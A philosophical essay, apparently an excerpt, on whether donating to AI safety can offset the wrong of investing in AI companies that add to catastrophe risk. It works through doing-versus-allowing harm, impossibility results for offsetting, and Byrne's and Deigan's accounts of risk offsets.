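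Kagan considers asking instead whether the victim would have died if the agent had not reacted as he did. That erases the distinction altogether, since a drowning woman would have lived if the bystander had not reacted by refusing to help. Howard-Snyder found a failure in the other direction. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death, and if he had stayed at home his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The prisoner would have died without Franz, but Franz obviously killed him. (An investor who says that somebody else would have put up the money is relying on a similar test.)

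Jonathan Bennett's definition illustrates the other half of Kagan's doubt. Bennett holds, roughly, that an agent does harm if most of the ways he could have moved would have avoided it, and allows harm if most of them would not have. This definition is reasonably clear, but it is hard to see why the number of harmless movements available should matter morally. Bennett concluded that the distinction has no moral importance in itself.

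Woollard's account, which is partly an answer to this challenge, makes the distinction depend on what belongs to whom. If a car happens to be standing between the boulder and Victor, and Bob drives it away, he allows Victor's death if the car is his own but does harm if it is Victor's. A critic may object that this puts a moral idea into what should be a plain description of events. Woollard replies that the moral idea belongs there, because doing harm is intruding on what is someone else's. The reply seems fair, though it means people who disagree about what belongs to whom may also disagree about who has done harm. A review of Woollard's later book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, argues that the account still misses some clear cases of doing harm.

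Other critics compare pairs of cases. James Rachels described two men, Smith and Jones, who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan also rejects the distinction, but he thinks this argument fails because Rachels assumes that each moral factor adds a fixed amount to the total in every case, when factors might instead multiply or interact. Netting seems open to the same criticism, since it depends on the assumption that the harm Mara does and the help she gives can be added together.

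Some evidence also suggests that judgements about harm depend on wording. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose a treatment plan for a disease expected to kill 600. When told that one plan would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same plan as one under which 400 people would die, only 22 per cent chose it. Perhaps people who condemn doing harm are only reacting to a loss. Kamm replies with the case of a driver who is taking five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom, shortly before a plague of snakes reaches the town. He may not run over a healthy person who is blocking the road, although the five also stand to lose the lives they have now.

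A newer objection is that the distinction between doing and allowing harm would leave people unable to do anything. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill note that almost any act will have both harmful and beneficial effects in the distant future that nobody can foresee. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025) reports their argument that doing good lacks the special moral weight of doing harm, so the benefits cannot cancel the harms and people should apparently do as little as possible. Unruh answers that doing harm is harder to justify only when the act raises somebody's risk in advance. Mara's investment, taken by itself, raises risk in this way, while an ordinary trip to the shops does not, so far as anyone can tell.

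### How much more doing harm might count

People who accept the distinction can still disagree about what it implies for offsets. One view, which might be called the weighted view, is that doing harm counts *k* times as much as preventing it. Mara would then have to prevent 8.3*k* expected deaths. If *k* is 100, she has to prevent 830, which means lowering everyone's risk by one in ten million. Dickens's price of half a cent to 15 cents for each dollar invested would become about 50 cents to $15.

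Nobody knows what *k* is, and it may not be a single number. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, which puts *k* above 5. But in Judith Jarvis Thomson's version of Foot's trolley case, a bystander who has harmed nobody so far can turn the trolley from five people onto one. Many people think the bystander may do so, which puts *k* at 5 or less, though Thomson later decided that the bystander may not. A moderate deontologist who would kill one person to save a million, but not to save five, has a *k* between 5 and a million.

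These cases also differ from Mara's because the killing is the only way to save the others. In a milder example from Foerster, a man is blocking the path to five people in danger, and the rescuer can get past only by stepping on his foot, which is plainly permissible. Mara's investment isn't necessary for anything her gift achieves. To excuse her, defenders of the weighted view have to add that help she could have given anyway counts towards justifying the harm, and Foot, Quinn and Woollard offer no support for that.

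On the strict view, no amount of help makes up for doing harm. Foerster finds a version of this view in Kant's distinction between perfect duties, which people must always fulfil, and imperfect duties, which they must fulfil only some of the time. Suppose someone must help either Gail or Ben but need not help both. If she helps Gail, she does nothing wrong by not helping Ben, but she is still not entitled to injure him. In the same way, a large gift to AI safety might excuse Mara from giving to the next charity that asks, but it could not excuse the investment.

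The strict view can still include a threshold for emergencies, since it denies only that a separate good deed makes a difference. But suppose an investor makes the same investment as Mara and then donates enough to lower everyone's risk by one in a thousand, which prevents 8.3 million expected deaths. Even with a threshold, the strict view has the uncomfortable implication that her investment was as wrong as if she had donated nothing, although Rosa would be very glad that this investor existed.

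### Four kinds of offset

John and colleagues call Marvin's case Arsonist's Indulgence, after the indulgences sinners once obtained from the Catholic Church by donating or doing good works. They sort offsets into four kinds by what the good act does for the victim of the bad one. The four things Hiroki might do about the brick over Gemma's foot are examples of these kinds.

| Kind of offset | Hiroki | A version for Mara | Could it make the harmful act permissible? |
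|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevention | Catches the brick | Pays for a safeguard that removes the danger her investment created | Possibly |
| Compensation of the victim | Pays Gemma's hospital bills | Pays people for the extra risk | No |
| Similar help to others | Protects bricklayers' feet | Protects other people from other AI systems | No |
| Unrelated help to others | Gives to a children's charity | Pays for malaria nets | No |

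The last column gives the verdict John and colleagues expect from standard theories that include constraints. They put ordinary carbon offsets in the same row as Marvin's gift. Burning fuel in one place and planting trees in another change the weather in different ways, so the two acts together still kill some people who would otherwise have lived. A filter that catches the carbon in a factory's own chimney would count as harm prevention. The closest equivalent in AI might be paying for safety work on the system that Mara's money helped to build.

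She would find it hard to compensate everyone she puts at risk. If one cent were fair payment for a one in a billion risk of death, which values an expected death at $10 million, she would owe the world's 8.3 billion people a total of $83 million. She would also have to pay in advance, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate.

Mara's gift to AI safety doesn't fully match any one row. Marvin kills one family and helps strangers in other countries, whereas Mara endangers and protects the same 8.3 billion people. Even if her gift reduces only dangers that other people created, it benefits her own potential victims, much as compensation would. This makes her gift better than Marvin's, but it may not make her investment permissible, because Hiroki still wronged Gemma by breaking her foot, however much he pays her.

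Most people who offset choose help of a similar kind, and few would offset a flight by donating to an opera house. John and colleagues doubt that the similarity matters in itself. For example, someone who cheats on her partner and pays a stranger to stay faithful has done nothing for her partner. The best reason they find for choosing a similar cause is that people who contribute to a harm ought to show they oppose it, partly so that others will help stop it. Ladish gave much the same reason for publicly offsetting his chatbot subscription. This is a good reason to give to AI safety, but it is not a reason to think the subscription or the investment was permissible.

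### From a paper cut to a murder

John and colleagues argue that the natural compromise, that people can offset small wrongs but not grave ones, is much harder to defend than it looks. They prove that no moral theory can satisfy all five of the following conditions.

- **Minimal Offsetting.** Similar help to others can make at least one otherwise wrong act permissible.
- **No Extreme Offsets.** At least one wrong act is so bad that no offset could make it permissible.
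- **Non-Arbitrariness.** If some offset can make a wrong act permissible, then some offset, perhaps a bigger one, can do the same for an act that is only negligibly worse.
- **Transitivity.** If one wrong act is at least as serious as another, and that is at least as serious as a third, then the first is at least as serious as the third.
- **Deontic Density.** If one wrong act is noticeably more serious than another, some possible act falls between them.

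The proof starts with a wrong act that somebody can offset. Minimal Offsetting guarantees that there is one. Deontic Density and Transitivity allow a series of acts that runs from this one to an act as terrible as one likes, with each act only very slightly worse than the one before. By Non-Arbitrariness, if an offset works for the first act, then some offset works for the second. The same reasoning applies to each later act, so some offset works even for the most terrible one, which contradicts No Extreme Offsets.

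John and colleagues build one such series from probabilities. It begins with a paper cut and ends with a murder, and each act in between has a slightly greater chance of being a murder than the one before. If a gun has a billion chambers and one bullet, firing it at Rosa raises her risk of death by as much as Mara's investment does. With two bullets the risk is two in a billion, and with a billion bullets she is certain to die. If some donation could make it permissible to fire the gun with one bullet, and adding one more bullet never made the shot impermissible whatever the donation, then some donation could make it permissible to fire the fully loaded gun.

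John and colleagues would give up Minimal Offsetting. They point out that people rarely accept offsets outside a few familiar areas. Someone who punches a colleague still acts wrongly if she then gives a large sum to an anti-bullying charity. A drawback of their answer is that someone who takes a flight that would be wrong without an offset still acts wrongly if she pays for trees to make up for it.

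The strict view violates the same condition, and the weighted view violates No Extreme Offsets. If *k* were 1,000, Marvin would be permitted to burn a family of six if he also prevented 6,000 deaths. At $3,000 to $5,000 a life, that would cost him $18 million to $30 million, which a billionaire could afford several times a year. Anyone who defends Mara on the grounds that she gave enough has to explain why the same defense doesn't work for Marvin.

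Giving up Transitivity would help only if acts could form a cycle, each at least as bad as the next, and John and colleagues see no reason to believe this about how wrong acts are. Giving up Deontic Density means saying that wrongs fall into separate classes with nothing in between. Extreme recklessness can be worse than a half-hearted intention to hurt, which counts against treating reckless and intentional injury as two such classes. An act with a 50 per cent chance of belonging to the worse of two classes also seems to fall between them.

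That leaves Non-Arbitrariness, which is probably the best one for a defender of AI offsets to drop. John and colleagues think dropping it would be absurd, because it could mean that $10,000 for workplace safety makes up for breaking a colleague's arm, while millions would not make up for breaking it very slightly more badly. Yet they accept a sharp line elsewhere, saying that for anyone who isn't an absolutist, some number of lives justifies a wrongful act when one life fewer would not. If so, perhaps one bullet can likewise determine whether an act can be offset.

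The comparison is imperfect, because a worse act in the rescue case needs only a few more lives to justify it, whereas no gift is ever enough beyond the line for offsets. A defender could reduce the jump by making the required gift grow steeply near the line. If nobody could offset a risk of 1 per cent or more to one person, for example, the gift might have to prevent twice the expected harm at a risk of 0.5 per cent, ten times at 0.9 per cent and a hundred times at 0.99 per cent. Just below the line, the required gift would already be more than anyone could give. The defender would still have to explain why the line is at 1 per cent and whether it applies to the risk to each person or to the total harm. Mara imposes a risk of one in a billion on each person, which is far below any plausible line for one person, but the total is 8.3 expected deaths, which is more than Marvin caused.

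The proof does not apply to a gift that prevents the harm altogether, because it covers only gifts that help people other than the victims. If a defender could show that Mara's gift was like catching the brick, they could keep all five conditions.

### Other attempts to draw the line

Askell suggested in 2016 that people can offset trivial wrongs at most, and gave three reasons that someone who judges acts by the harm they do could accept. First, the worse an act is, the less likely it is that doing it and then offsetting it is the agent's best option. Second, weakening the norm that people should behave well, rather than behave badly and offset it, is very harmful. Third, someone who becomes the kind of person who offsets serious harms will probably do more damage over a lifetime than someone who tries to avoid them. But Askell found it troubling that all three reasons depend on circumstances.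 They might not apply if a murderer's gift were large enough and nobody ever found out.

The blogger Scott Alexander had tried to construct such a case. Slate Star Codex's *Ethics Offsets* imagines a millionaire who wants to kill a man he dislikes. At the time, an estimated $3,340 given to global health would save a life, so the millionaire gives a hundred times as much to be safe. He also pays for more police officers to offset any police time the murder would waste, and pays the neighbours' taxes to offset any fear it causes them. Alexander could find only one objection, that the millionaire would be crossing a line that less careful people might then cross too, and he thought the millionaire could perhaps offset that as well.

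Alexander later proposed an answer in Slate Star Codex's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017). It distinguishes axiology, which concerns what makes the world better or worse, from morality, the rules that people in a community rely on each other to keep. He concludes that "you can offset axiology, but not morality." A power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year makes the world worse but breaks no moral rule, so its owner can make up for the emissions by preventing 1.1 million tons elsewhere. Spitting in a stranger's face does much less damage but breaks a moral rule, and paying to prevent somebody else from spitting would not make up for it.

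By this test Mara can probably offset her investment, even by paying for malaria nets, because few people regard buying shares in an AI company as a breach of trust. But her case then depends on what her neighbours happen to condemn. An investor in a slave ship in 1700 may have broken no rule that her neighbours recognised, but no donation would have made her investment acceptable.

Alexander himself raised a related doubt about offsetting meat-eating. If activists are trying to establish a rule against eating meat, a person who eats it makes that harder, and paying to offset the harm to animals doesn't change this. The OpenAI employee who asked safety staff to pledge to do no capabilities work was trying to establish a similar rule, and colleagues who offset instead may have made that harder.

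Foerster's discussion of rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules that would have the best results, gives Alexander some support. If the best rules are those that would do the most good when people *obey* them, they should require people to give without doing harm. But a rule that permits offsets might do more good when people *accept* it, because more of them would live up to it. Foerster doesn't claim that it would, since ordinary morality is also fairly easy to live up to and arguably does not allow offsets.

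A third proposal starts from the limits on what people can be morally required to do. In "Lifetime Prerogatives and Moral Offsetting", a 2022 talk at the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar*, Theron Pummer of the University of St Andrews argued that people are not required to help at every opportunity, or to remove every small risk they impose, because either would take over their lives. How much can still be required of someone on a given day depends on what she has done, or will do, for others over her lifetime. Past or future help can therefore make it permissible to fail to help now, and sometimes to do harm. This might imply that someone who gives more to charity is permitted to take more Sunday drives, even if the charity's work is unrelated to carbon emissions.

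Pummer's view has an odd result for AI, because a donation seems to count according to how much the giver sacrifices, not how much risk she removes. A rich investor whose gift makes no difference to her life might do little to justify the risk she imposes, while a teacher who gives up a tenth of her salary might be free to pay for a chatbot. Pummer adds that such efforts may not excuse the breach of a duty owed to a particular person, which would explain why Marvin can't appeal to them. Mara's investment falls somewhere between these cases. The risk to Rosa is as small as the risk from a good many Sunday drives, but the total risk is as large as that of several thousand long-haul flights. People may drive on Sundays because giving up every such activity would be too great a sacrifice, whereas Mara would lose very little by choosing a different fund.

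### What Mara would still owe

Even if no gift can make Mara's investment permissible, she may still have reason to give. John and colleagues think a passenger who takes a wrongful flight may be obliged to donate afterwards, and that this may explain why offsetting looks so plausible. On this explanation, people correctly notice that the passenger ought to give, but wrongly infer that if she gives, she has done nothing wrong.

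The legal philosophers John Gardner and Joseph Raz describe compensation in a similar way. Someone who injures another person has done wrong even if he later pays compensation, and refusing to pay may be a second wrong. This also suggests how much Mara owes. A thief who takes $100 has to give back $100, however much worse stealing is than failing to give. Similarly, Mara could owe a gift that removes 8.3 expected deaths even if doing harm counts for a hundred times as much as preventing it.

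Her duty to remove the danger may also be stronger than an ordinary duty to help. In Nathan Hanna's example, a woman put poison in a teapot this morning, and one person will drink from it this afternoon. She can either warn him or save five strangers from drowning. If she had nothing to do with the poison, she should save the five. But since she put it there, Hanna thinks she must warn the one. She may not, however, drive over an innocent person lying unconscious on a mountain road, even if that is the only way to reach five people who are about to drink the tea. So even if her duty to remove the danger is stronger, it doesn't entitle her to do more harm.

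Ingmar Persson finds this hard to justify. He thinks it is somewhat self-indulgent to care more about the rights one has violated oneself than about everyone else's. Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, prefers to treat such cases as unusual ways of allowing harm, in which agents have an extra reason to act because they helped create the threat. On either Hanna's or Unruh's account, Mara should give to AI safety before other causes if her gift can reduce the danger she added. She also can't raise the money by making a second investment of the same kind.

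If Mara can reduce only other people's contributions to the danger, it is less clear that she is repairing anything. Victor Tadros allows that two wrongdoers may have to compensate each other's victims if each can do so more efficiently than compensating their own. Two investors in rival AI companies might be in that position if each understood the other's company better than their own. Otherwise, people ordinarily have to make amends to those they have wronged, although in Mara's case her gift would help those same people anyway.

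Foerster advises people who know they will not do everything they should to start with whatever achieves the most for the effort. He calls this moral triaging and compares them to doctors after a disaster, who first treat the patients they can help most. Suppose an engineer at an AI company believes that she ought to resign and ought to donate a tenth of her pay, but knows that resigning would take more resolve than she has at the moment. Foerster would probably tell her to start with the donation, but moral triaging does not make it permissible for her to stay.

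## The view that a donation cancels added risk if it lowers the same risk in time

If preventing harm never makes up for doing it, Mara's gift is a separate act that leaves her investment as wrong as it was. Byrne thinks some gifts can make up for added risk. If someone has only made another person's death more likely, and she makes it less likely by the same amount before the danger could kill him, Byrne holds that she has not wronged him, even if he dies.

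### Swapping the revolver

Byrne, in *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die*, imagines a gunslinger about to play one round of Russian roulette with a man called Ben. The gunslinger has four bullets and a revolver with eight chambers, so Ben's chance of dying is 4/8. Before he loads the gun, a woman called Annie swaps it for one with six chambers. He loads his four bullets, spins the cylinder, fires and kills Ben.

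Annie raised Ben's chance of dying from 4/8 to 4/6, but she didn't kill him, and there was never any chance that she would. Byrne calls this a mere risk imposition, which means raising the risk that someone dies without raising the risk that you kill them. Byrne takes it as obvious that Annie still wronged Ben, and asks why her act wronged him.

Byrne concludes that Annie wronged Ben by making his death more likely. Her wrong can't be explained by saying that Ben would have lived if she had left the revolver alone. The gunslinger would then have spun the eight-chambered gun with a slightly different force, and a difference of a hundredth of a newton could have put a bullet or an empty chamber under the firing pin. Byrne holds that there is no fact about exactly how hard he would have spun it, and so no fact about whether Ben would have lived. Helping to cause the death, if Annie did, isn't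 enough to wrong Ben either. Someone who sends a friend to the shops helps to cause a death if the friend runs over a pedestrian on the way, but she hasn't wronged the pedestrian. A bystander who caught the gunslinger's eye before the spin would also have affected whether Ben died, without wronging him.

In a second version of the story, Annie swaps the revolvers and then steals one of the four bullets. The gunslinger puts three bullets into six chambers and again kills Ben. The swap raised Ben's chance of dying from 4/8 to 4/6, and the theft lowered it to 3/6, which equals the original 4/8. Byrne concludes that this time Annie did not wrong him.

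A critic might say that she still did something that raised the risk. But that would also be true if she had gone on to steal every bullet, and then Ben would clearly have had no complaint. The critic might also say that she should have stolen more bullets. Byrne replies that a bystander who stole none would also have failed to help Ben, and that failing to help someone does not wrong him.

This conclusion is narrower than the one Mara wants. Byrne is asking whether Annie wronged Ben, not whether she acted permissibly, and thinks it would surely have been impermissible for her to leave the other bullets if she could have taken them at no cost. If Byrne's view covers Mara, then Rosa has no complaint about the investment, but Mara may still have done less than she should. (Byrne also discusses only cases in which the threatened harm happens, and leaves open whether a risk that comes to nothing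 wrongs anyone.)

### Risk as a balance in an account

Byrne argues that offsetting a mere risk imposition prevents it from wronging anyone, while offsetting other kinds of risk does not. Byrne's best guess at the reason is that mere risk is fungible, meaning any unit of it is interchangeable with any other.

Money in a bank account is fungible too. If a philanthropist pays $1,000 into an animal rights charity's account and later hacks in and moves $1,000 out, a fur trader can't complain that she made the charity richer. It makes no sense to ask whether she took the same dollars she gave. The fur trader could only complain about the balance, which is what it would have been without her. Similarly, nobody can identify one sixth of Ben's risk as Annie's. They can only ask whether his total risk is higher than it would have been without her, and after the theft it isn't.

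One might object that Annie supplied the gun that killed Ben, just as an investor could have paid for the computers that ran a fatal AI system. Byrne replies that if the choice of gun mattered, the exact time and place of Ben's death should matter too, yet the bystander who caught the gunslinger's eye changed both without wronging anyone. The objector could say that Annie swapped the guns on purpose, whereas the bystander caught his eye by accident. But a bystander who coughed on purpose to delay the shot by a second would not have wronged Ben either, so Byrne's reply seems to hold.

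Byrne extends the idea, more tentatively, to buying meat. In a simple model, a butcher orders 20 new chickens each time he sells 20, so each purchase has a one in 20 chance of leading to 20 more deaths. Real suppliers work in far larger batches and over many weeks. During that time, small changes affect the weather, which affects what thousands of other people have for dinner. Byrne argues that there is then no fact about whether one purchase led to a new order, and the buyer has only raised the risk that more chickens will die. She could offset her purchase by paying another shopper $10 to have pasta instead. A chatbot subscription may be similar, since probably no data centre's existence depends on one customer's $20 a month.

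### Bullets and barrels

Byrne's thesis reaches a different conclusion when the agent kills someone herself. Annie fires a bullet into the air and then stops someone else from doing the same, so Ben, who is walking nearby, is no more likely to die than he would have been without her. But her bullet lands on his head and kills him. She has wronged him because she killed him, and this would be true even if she had stopped three or four other bullets.

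The philosopher Caspar Hare used a similar case against carbon offsets. Aggie owns a factory on the west bank of a river and a waste-processing plant on the east bank, and taking waste across is expensive. Her factory dumps a barrel of toxic waste into the river, and her plant later removes a different barrel that a farm upstream had dumped. Aggie's barrel floats downstream and ruins Bertie's crop. Hare says that Aggie wronged Bertie even though she left the number of barrels in the river unchanged, and that people who emit carbon and offset it are in the same position.

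Byrne agrees about Aggie but disagrees about carbon emissions. Aggie ruined Bertie's crop, whereas a passenger whose flight warms the atmosphere makes floods more likely but does not herself flood anyone's house. The difference does not depend on barrels being easier to trace than carbon dioxide. Byrne points out that someone who sneezed on a neighbour and gave him the plague wronged him, even if nobody at the time could have known where he caught it.

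John Broome's account of the weather seems to conflict with this. According to *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* (Elson 2024), Broome claims that a person's emissions often partly cause a particular tornado that would not otherwise have happened. Byrne denies that there is any fact about what the weather would have been, but Byrne's defence of carbon offsets doesn't depend on that denial. Even if the passenger did help to cause a fatal tornado, she may have caused a death only in the same sense as the woman who sent her friend to the shops.

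*Who's Responsible for Offset Harms?* (2020) gives another version of Hare's puzzle. A polluter sees her neighbour about to pour his waste into the river, pays him to get rid of it more cleanly, and then dumps her own, which ruins a farm downstream. The post rejects the tempting answer that the polluter alone is responsible. One reason to agree is that the neighbour was about to ruin the same farm and stopped only because she paid him. But blaming the neighbour as well would not clear the polluter, since her waste did the damage.

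Other defenders of offsetting think it matters less whose waste does the damage. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, distinguish possibly changing who suffers a harm from making someone's prospects worse. *Another Shake of the Bag* (2025) defends an example of this distinction, in which someone shakes a bag before a ball is drawn from it to decide who will suffer. Shaking the bag may change who suffers, but it doesn't raise anyone's chance of suffering.

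In an earlier case, Barry and Cullity describe a woman who drives a boat on a lake that supplies a town with water. Her boat releases toxin, and she later filters the same amount out of the lake. They judge that she acts permissibly. Byrne adds that if Ben drinks some of the toxin from her boat, she has poisoned him, and so wronged him, whatever his chances were beforehand. Both judgements could be correct, since an act can be permissible and still wrong somebody, but they have different implications for Rosa. If only Rosa's prospects matter, a gift that restores them is enough, but if Byrne is right, she also needs to know whether Mara would have killed her.

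### Creating a danger or adding to one

Byrne thinks people can usually tell by instinct whether someone has killed. If an attacker leaves a man helpless in a field and he dies of cold that night, the attacker killed him, but not if lightning kills him first. For harder cases, Byrne suggests asking whether the agent created the danger or only added to an existing one.

The test comes from a case in which the gunslinger is practising with blanks. Annie secretly replaces one of them with a live round, and he fires it at Ben. Annie killed Ben, and she would have killed him even if the gun had also held 50,000 blanks. Ben was in no danger of being shot before she intervened, whereas in the original game of roulette he already had a 4/8 chance of dying, and Annie only increased it.

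In a more difficult case, Annie steals Ben's cycling helmet and a car hits him on his way home. He dies of a head injury that the helmet would have prevented. Helmets don't save every cyclist, so Ben was already in some danger of dying in a crash before the theft. Byrne tentatively concludes that Annie added to the danger and did not kill him. If helmets made cyclists completely safe, she would have created the danger, and Byrne thinks she would have killed him.

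The test's weakness is that its result depends on how one describes the danger. If it is the danger of dying at all, nobody ever creates it, because everyone might already die of a heart attack. If it is the danger of dying from one particular live round, the description covers too much, because it includes Ben choking on that round after the gunslinger throws it at him. Byrne admits to having no general way to find the right description.

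The difficulty also affects Hare's barrels. The upstream farm's barrel already threatened Bertie's crop, so Aggie seems only to have added to the danger from toxic waste, yet she plainly ruined the crop. The test gives the right answer if we describe the danger as waste from *Aggie's* barrel. But if we describe dangers that narrowly, Annie also created a new one in the roulette game, that of being shot with the six-chambered revolver. The test may help with some unclear cases, but it can't replace the judgement about who did the killing.

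The broad description is better for Mara, because Rosa already had a 2 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe before Mara invested, and Mara only added to it. On a narrower description, the danger from the particular system that her company builds next may be entirely new, and the people building it may be creating that danger. The answer could therefore differ between a shareholder and an engineer. Byrne trusts instinct more than the test, and instinct probably favours Mara too. If a system built by her company killed everyone, hardly anyone would say that Mara had killed eight billion people. Her investment seems more like swapping the revolver than firing a bullet into the air.

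### Double Roulette

Even if the risk is of the right kind, the reduction has to come in time. In Byrne's case Double Roulette, two gunslingers plan to play Russian roulette with Ben on the same day, each with four bullets and an eight-chambered revolver. Annie steals two of the first gunslinger's bullets. He loads the other two and fires, and nothing happens. Hours later, she swaps the second gunslinger's revolver for one with six chambers. He loads his four bullets, fires and kills Ben.

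Ben's chance of dying that day is one minus the product of his chances of surviving each game. At the start, his chance of surviving both is 1/2 × 1/2, or 16/64, so his chance of dying is 48/64.

| | First game | Second game | Chance of surviving both | Chance of dying that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Annie acts | 4/8 | 4/8 | 16/64 | 48/64 |
| After she steals two bullets | 2/8 | 4/8 | 24/64 | 40/64 |
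| After she swaps the second revolver | 2/8 | 4/6 | 16/64 | 48/64 |

(Byrne's preprint gives 16/64 in place of 40/64. That was Ben's chance of surviving at the start, not his chance of dying after the theft.)

Byrne thinks it obvious that Annie wronged Ben by swapping the second revolver, even though the theft lowers his risk of dying over the whole day by 8/64 and the swap raises it by the same amount. When she made the swap, Ben had already survived the first game, so the theft could no longer reduce his risk. The swap raised his chance of dying from 4/8 to 4/6.

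Byrne says that a risk *manifests* at the moment the trigger is pulled. For an offset to work, the agent must both raise and lower the risk before any of it manifests. She can do either first. In the original game, the offset would still have worked if Annie had stolen the bullet a second before swapping the revolvers. A long gap between the two acts matters only because it gives someone time to pull the trigger.

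To explain this, Byrne compares an offset to shopping. Annie puts $10 in a charity shop's honesty box and leaves with a $10 dress. She has bought a dress, not made a donation and committed a theft that cancel out. But if she puts in $10 on Monday and takes nothing, then takes a dress on Friday without paying, she has donated to a charity and later stolen from it. Byrne suspects that whatever makes the payment and the taking of the dress a single purchase also makes the swap and the theft a single harmless intervention, but doesn't say what it is.

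The delay alone can't separate the purchase from the theft, because Annie would have bought the dress if she had told the shop on Monday that she was paying for it and would collect it on Friday. So perhaps her two acts have to be parts of one plan. Mara could meet that condition by deciding on the gift when she decides to invest, but she couldn't count an old donation made with no investment in mind.

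It is also unclear whether the two acts must concern the same danger. Byrne thinks they must, because otherwise the agent can't meet the timing condition. But Annie could steal the first gunslinger's bullets and swap the second one's revolver before either fires. She would then meet the timing condition with two different dangers, and Ben's chance of surviving the day would be the same as before she came. This could matter to Mara, who might fund a company whose systems could escape human control and give to a group that tries to stop terrorists from using AI to design a disease. If both dangers are still to come, Rosa's total chance of dying is unchanged, but Mara has made one way of dying more likely and another less likely.

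### Trading weights on a scale

*Offsetting Harm* (Deigan 2021) reaches a similar position from a different starting point. In the paper's example, a villain's machine is about to give an innocent person a mildly painful electric shock. The more weight there is on a scale, the more the shock will hurt. The scale now holds 7 pounds, and a bystander can take a weight off only by putting one on or by paying a large fee.

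| What the bystander does | Weight when the shock comes | Deigan's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 pounds | Permissible |
| Adds an unwanted 1-pound weight | 8 pounds | Wrong |
| Adds a 1-pound weight and takes a 2-pound weight | 6 pounds | Permissible |
| Adds a red 1-pound weight and takes a blue one, because she prefers blue | 7 pounds | Permissible |

The red and blue weights are the most useful case for Mara, because the victim gains nothing from the exchange. Deigan argues that the bystander does harm, although the victim ends up no worse off. The red weight is still on the scale when the shock comes and makes the shock worse than it would be without that weight. Taking off the blue weight does not change this. Deigan therefore rejects the explanation that the exchange is permissible because the bystander does no harm, which is how Broome defends carbon offsets.

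The usual excuses for doing harm don't apply either. The victim hasn't consented, and getting a weight in a nicer colour isn't good enough to justify hurting anyone. A doctor who amputates a patient's right leg without permission in order to save the left acts wrongly, even if the patient is no worse off overall. Deigan concludes that the constraint against doing harm is mistaken, and would replace it with a constraint against letting one's *net* contribution to a harm rise above zero. The new rule still forbids ordinary violence. If someone punches a stranger, the whole injury is her contribution, and offsetting all of it would mean leaving no injury.

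Deigan's rule gives each harm its own balance, so it differs from netting. A bystander who stops the villain from giving the shock, and then gives the victim an equally strong shock herself, acts wrongly. The victim suffers no more than he would have, but the second shock is a new harm, and she contributed all of it. Deigan thinks even different aspects of the same harm need separate balances. If one scale controlled the shock's strength and another its duration, the bystander would not be permitted to move a weight from one to the other without the victim's consent. An offset is possible only if the harm is coming whatever the agent does, and she makes her additions and subtractions before its severity is settled.

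An agent may profit from an offset of this kind. In another of Deigan's cases, a villain has already poisoned a well, and someone adds 10 milligrams more poison along with an enzyme that neutralises at least that much. She is paid $1,000 to add the poison and spends $950 on the enzyme, which is why she doesn't add the enzyme alone. She makes $50, the water is no more harmful than before, and Deigan considers her action permissible. Mara also expects to profit from her investment, and on this view that is no objection to her offset.

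Deigan admits it is hard to say why the rule should hold. Many philosophers, including Quinn and Woollard, base the constraint against doing harm on people's authority over their own bodies. But the victim suffers the same pain without his consent whether the bystander exchanges two weights or replaces the villain's shock with her own, so it isn't clear why only the replacement violates his authority. Byrne could answer that the bystander herself shocks the victim when she replaces the villain's shock, whereas the villain shocks him when she exchanges the weights.

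Deigan's rule concerns a harm that is certain to happen but could be more or less severe. An AI catastrophe may never happen, and extinction can't be more or less severe for its victims, who all die. To cover Mara, the rule would have to apply to how likely a harm is as well as how bad it is. It fits smaller harms more easily, such as thefts committed with the help of AI, where the amount stolen can vary. An investor who made those thefts larger could offset this by funding something that made the same thefts smaller, but not by funding protection against a different crime.

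### When a catastrophe would not kill everyone

When the risk is human extinction, Mara can easily meet the condition that her gift must protect the people she endangered, because both the risk she adds and the protection she funds extend to everyone on earth. Stefánsson's objection that carbon offsets mostly protect the wrong people has much less force here, since extinction could not kill Rosa and spare someone else.

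Most of the disasters that AI might cause would be smaller. An attack on a power grid or a failure in a hospital system would kill people only in some places. Suppose that Mara's company runs such systems for a billion people, and her investment raises each user's chance of death by 8.3 in a billion. Her gift lowers the chance by one in a billion for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. The gift prevents as many expected deaths as the investment adds, 8.3, but each user is still worse off by 7.3 in a billion, while the other 7.3 billion people are each better off by one in a billion. To restore the users' safety with the same kind of gift, she would have to give 8.3 times as much. Paying for safety work on the systems they use might cost less.

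John and colleagues discuss a similar case from Barry and Cullity, in which two rivers each have a town downstream. Someone goes boating on one river, which poisons its water slightly, and runs a filter on the other, which makes that water cleaner by the same amount. The people in the first town are in more danger and get nothing from the filter. If Mara's investment mostly endangers one group and her gift mostly protects another, she is in the boater's position.

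Delay can also make the people Mara protects different from the people she endangered. If a gift takes 20 years to have any effect, some of the people she endangered will have died of other causes by then, and many of those she protects will have been born after she invested. Even when the risk is extinction, the two groups are the same only if the danger and the protection cover the same years.

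### When safety research comes too late

Byrne's timing condition is probably harder for Mara to meet than the condition about people. Suppose her investment helps a company release a dangerous system in 2028, and her gift pays for research that produces a working safeguard in 2031. If the 2028 system causes no catastrophe before a newer one replaces it, its danger has passed, just as the danger from the first gunslinger had passed once he fired and missed. The safeguard then protects people from later systems. The two changes in risk may add up to zero, but the safeguard came too late to protect Rosa from the extra danger she faced.

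It is less clear when an AI system exposes people to risk than when a revolver does, because a revolver fires at one moment, while a system that stays in use could go wrong on any day. If the system is equally dangerous in each of four years and the safeguard arrives after three, the safeguard can remove at most a quarter of the risk that Mara added. People have already been exposed to the rest, even if no harm occurred.

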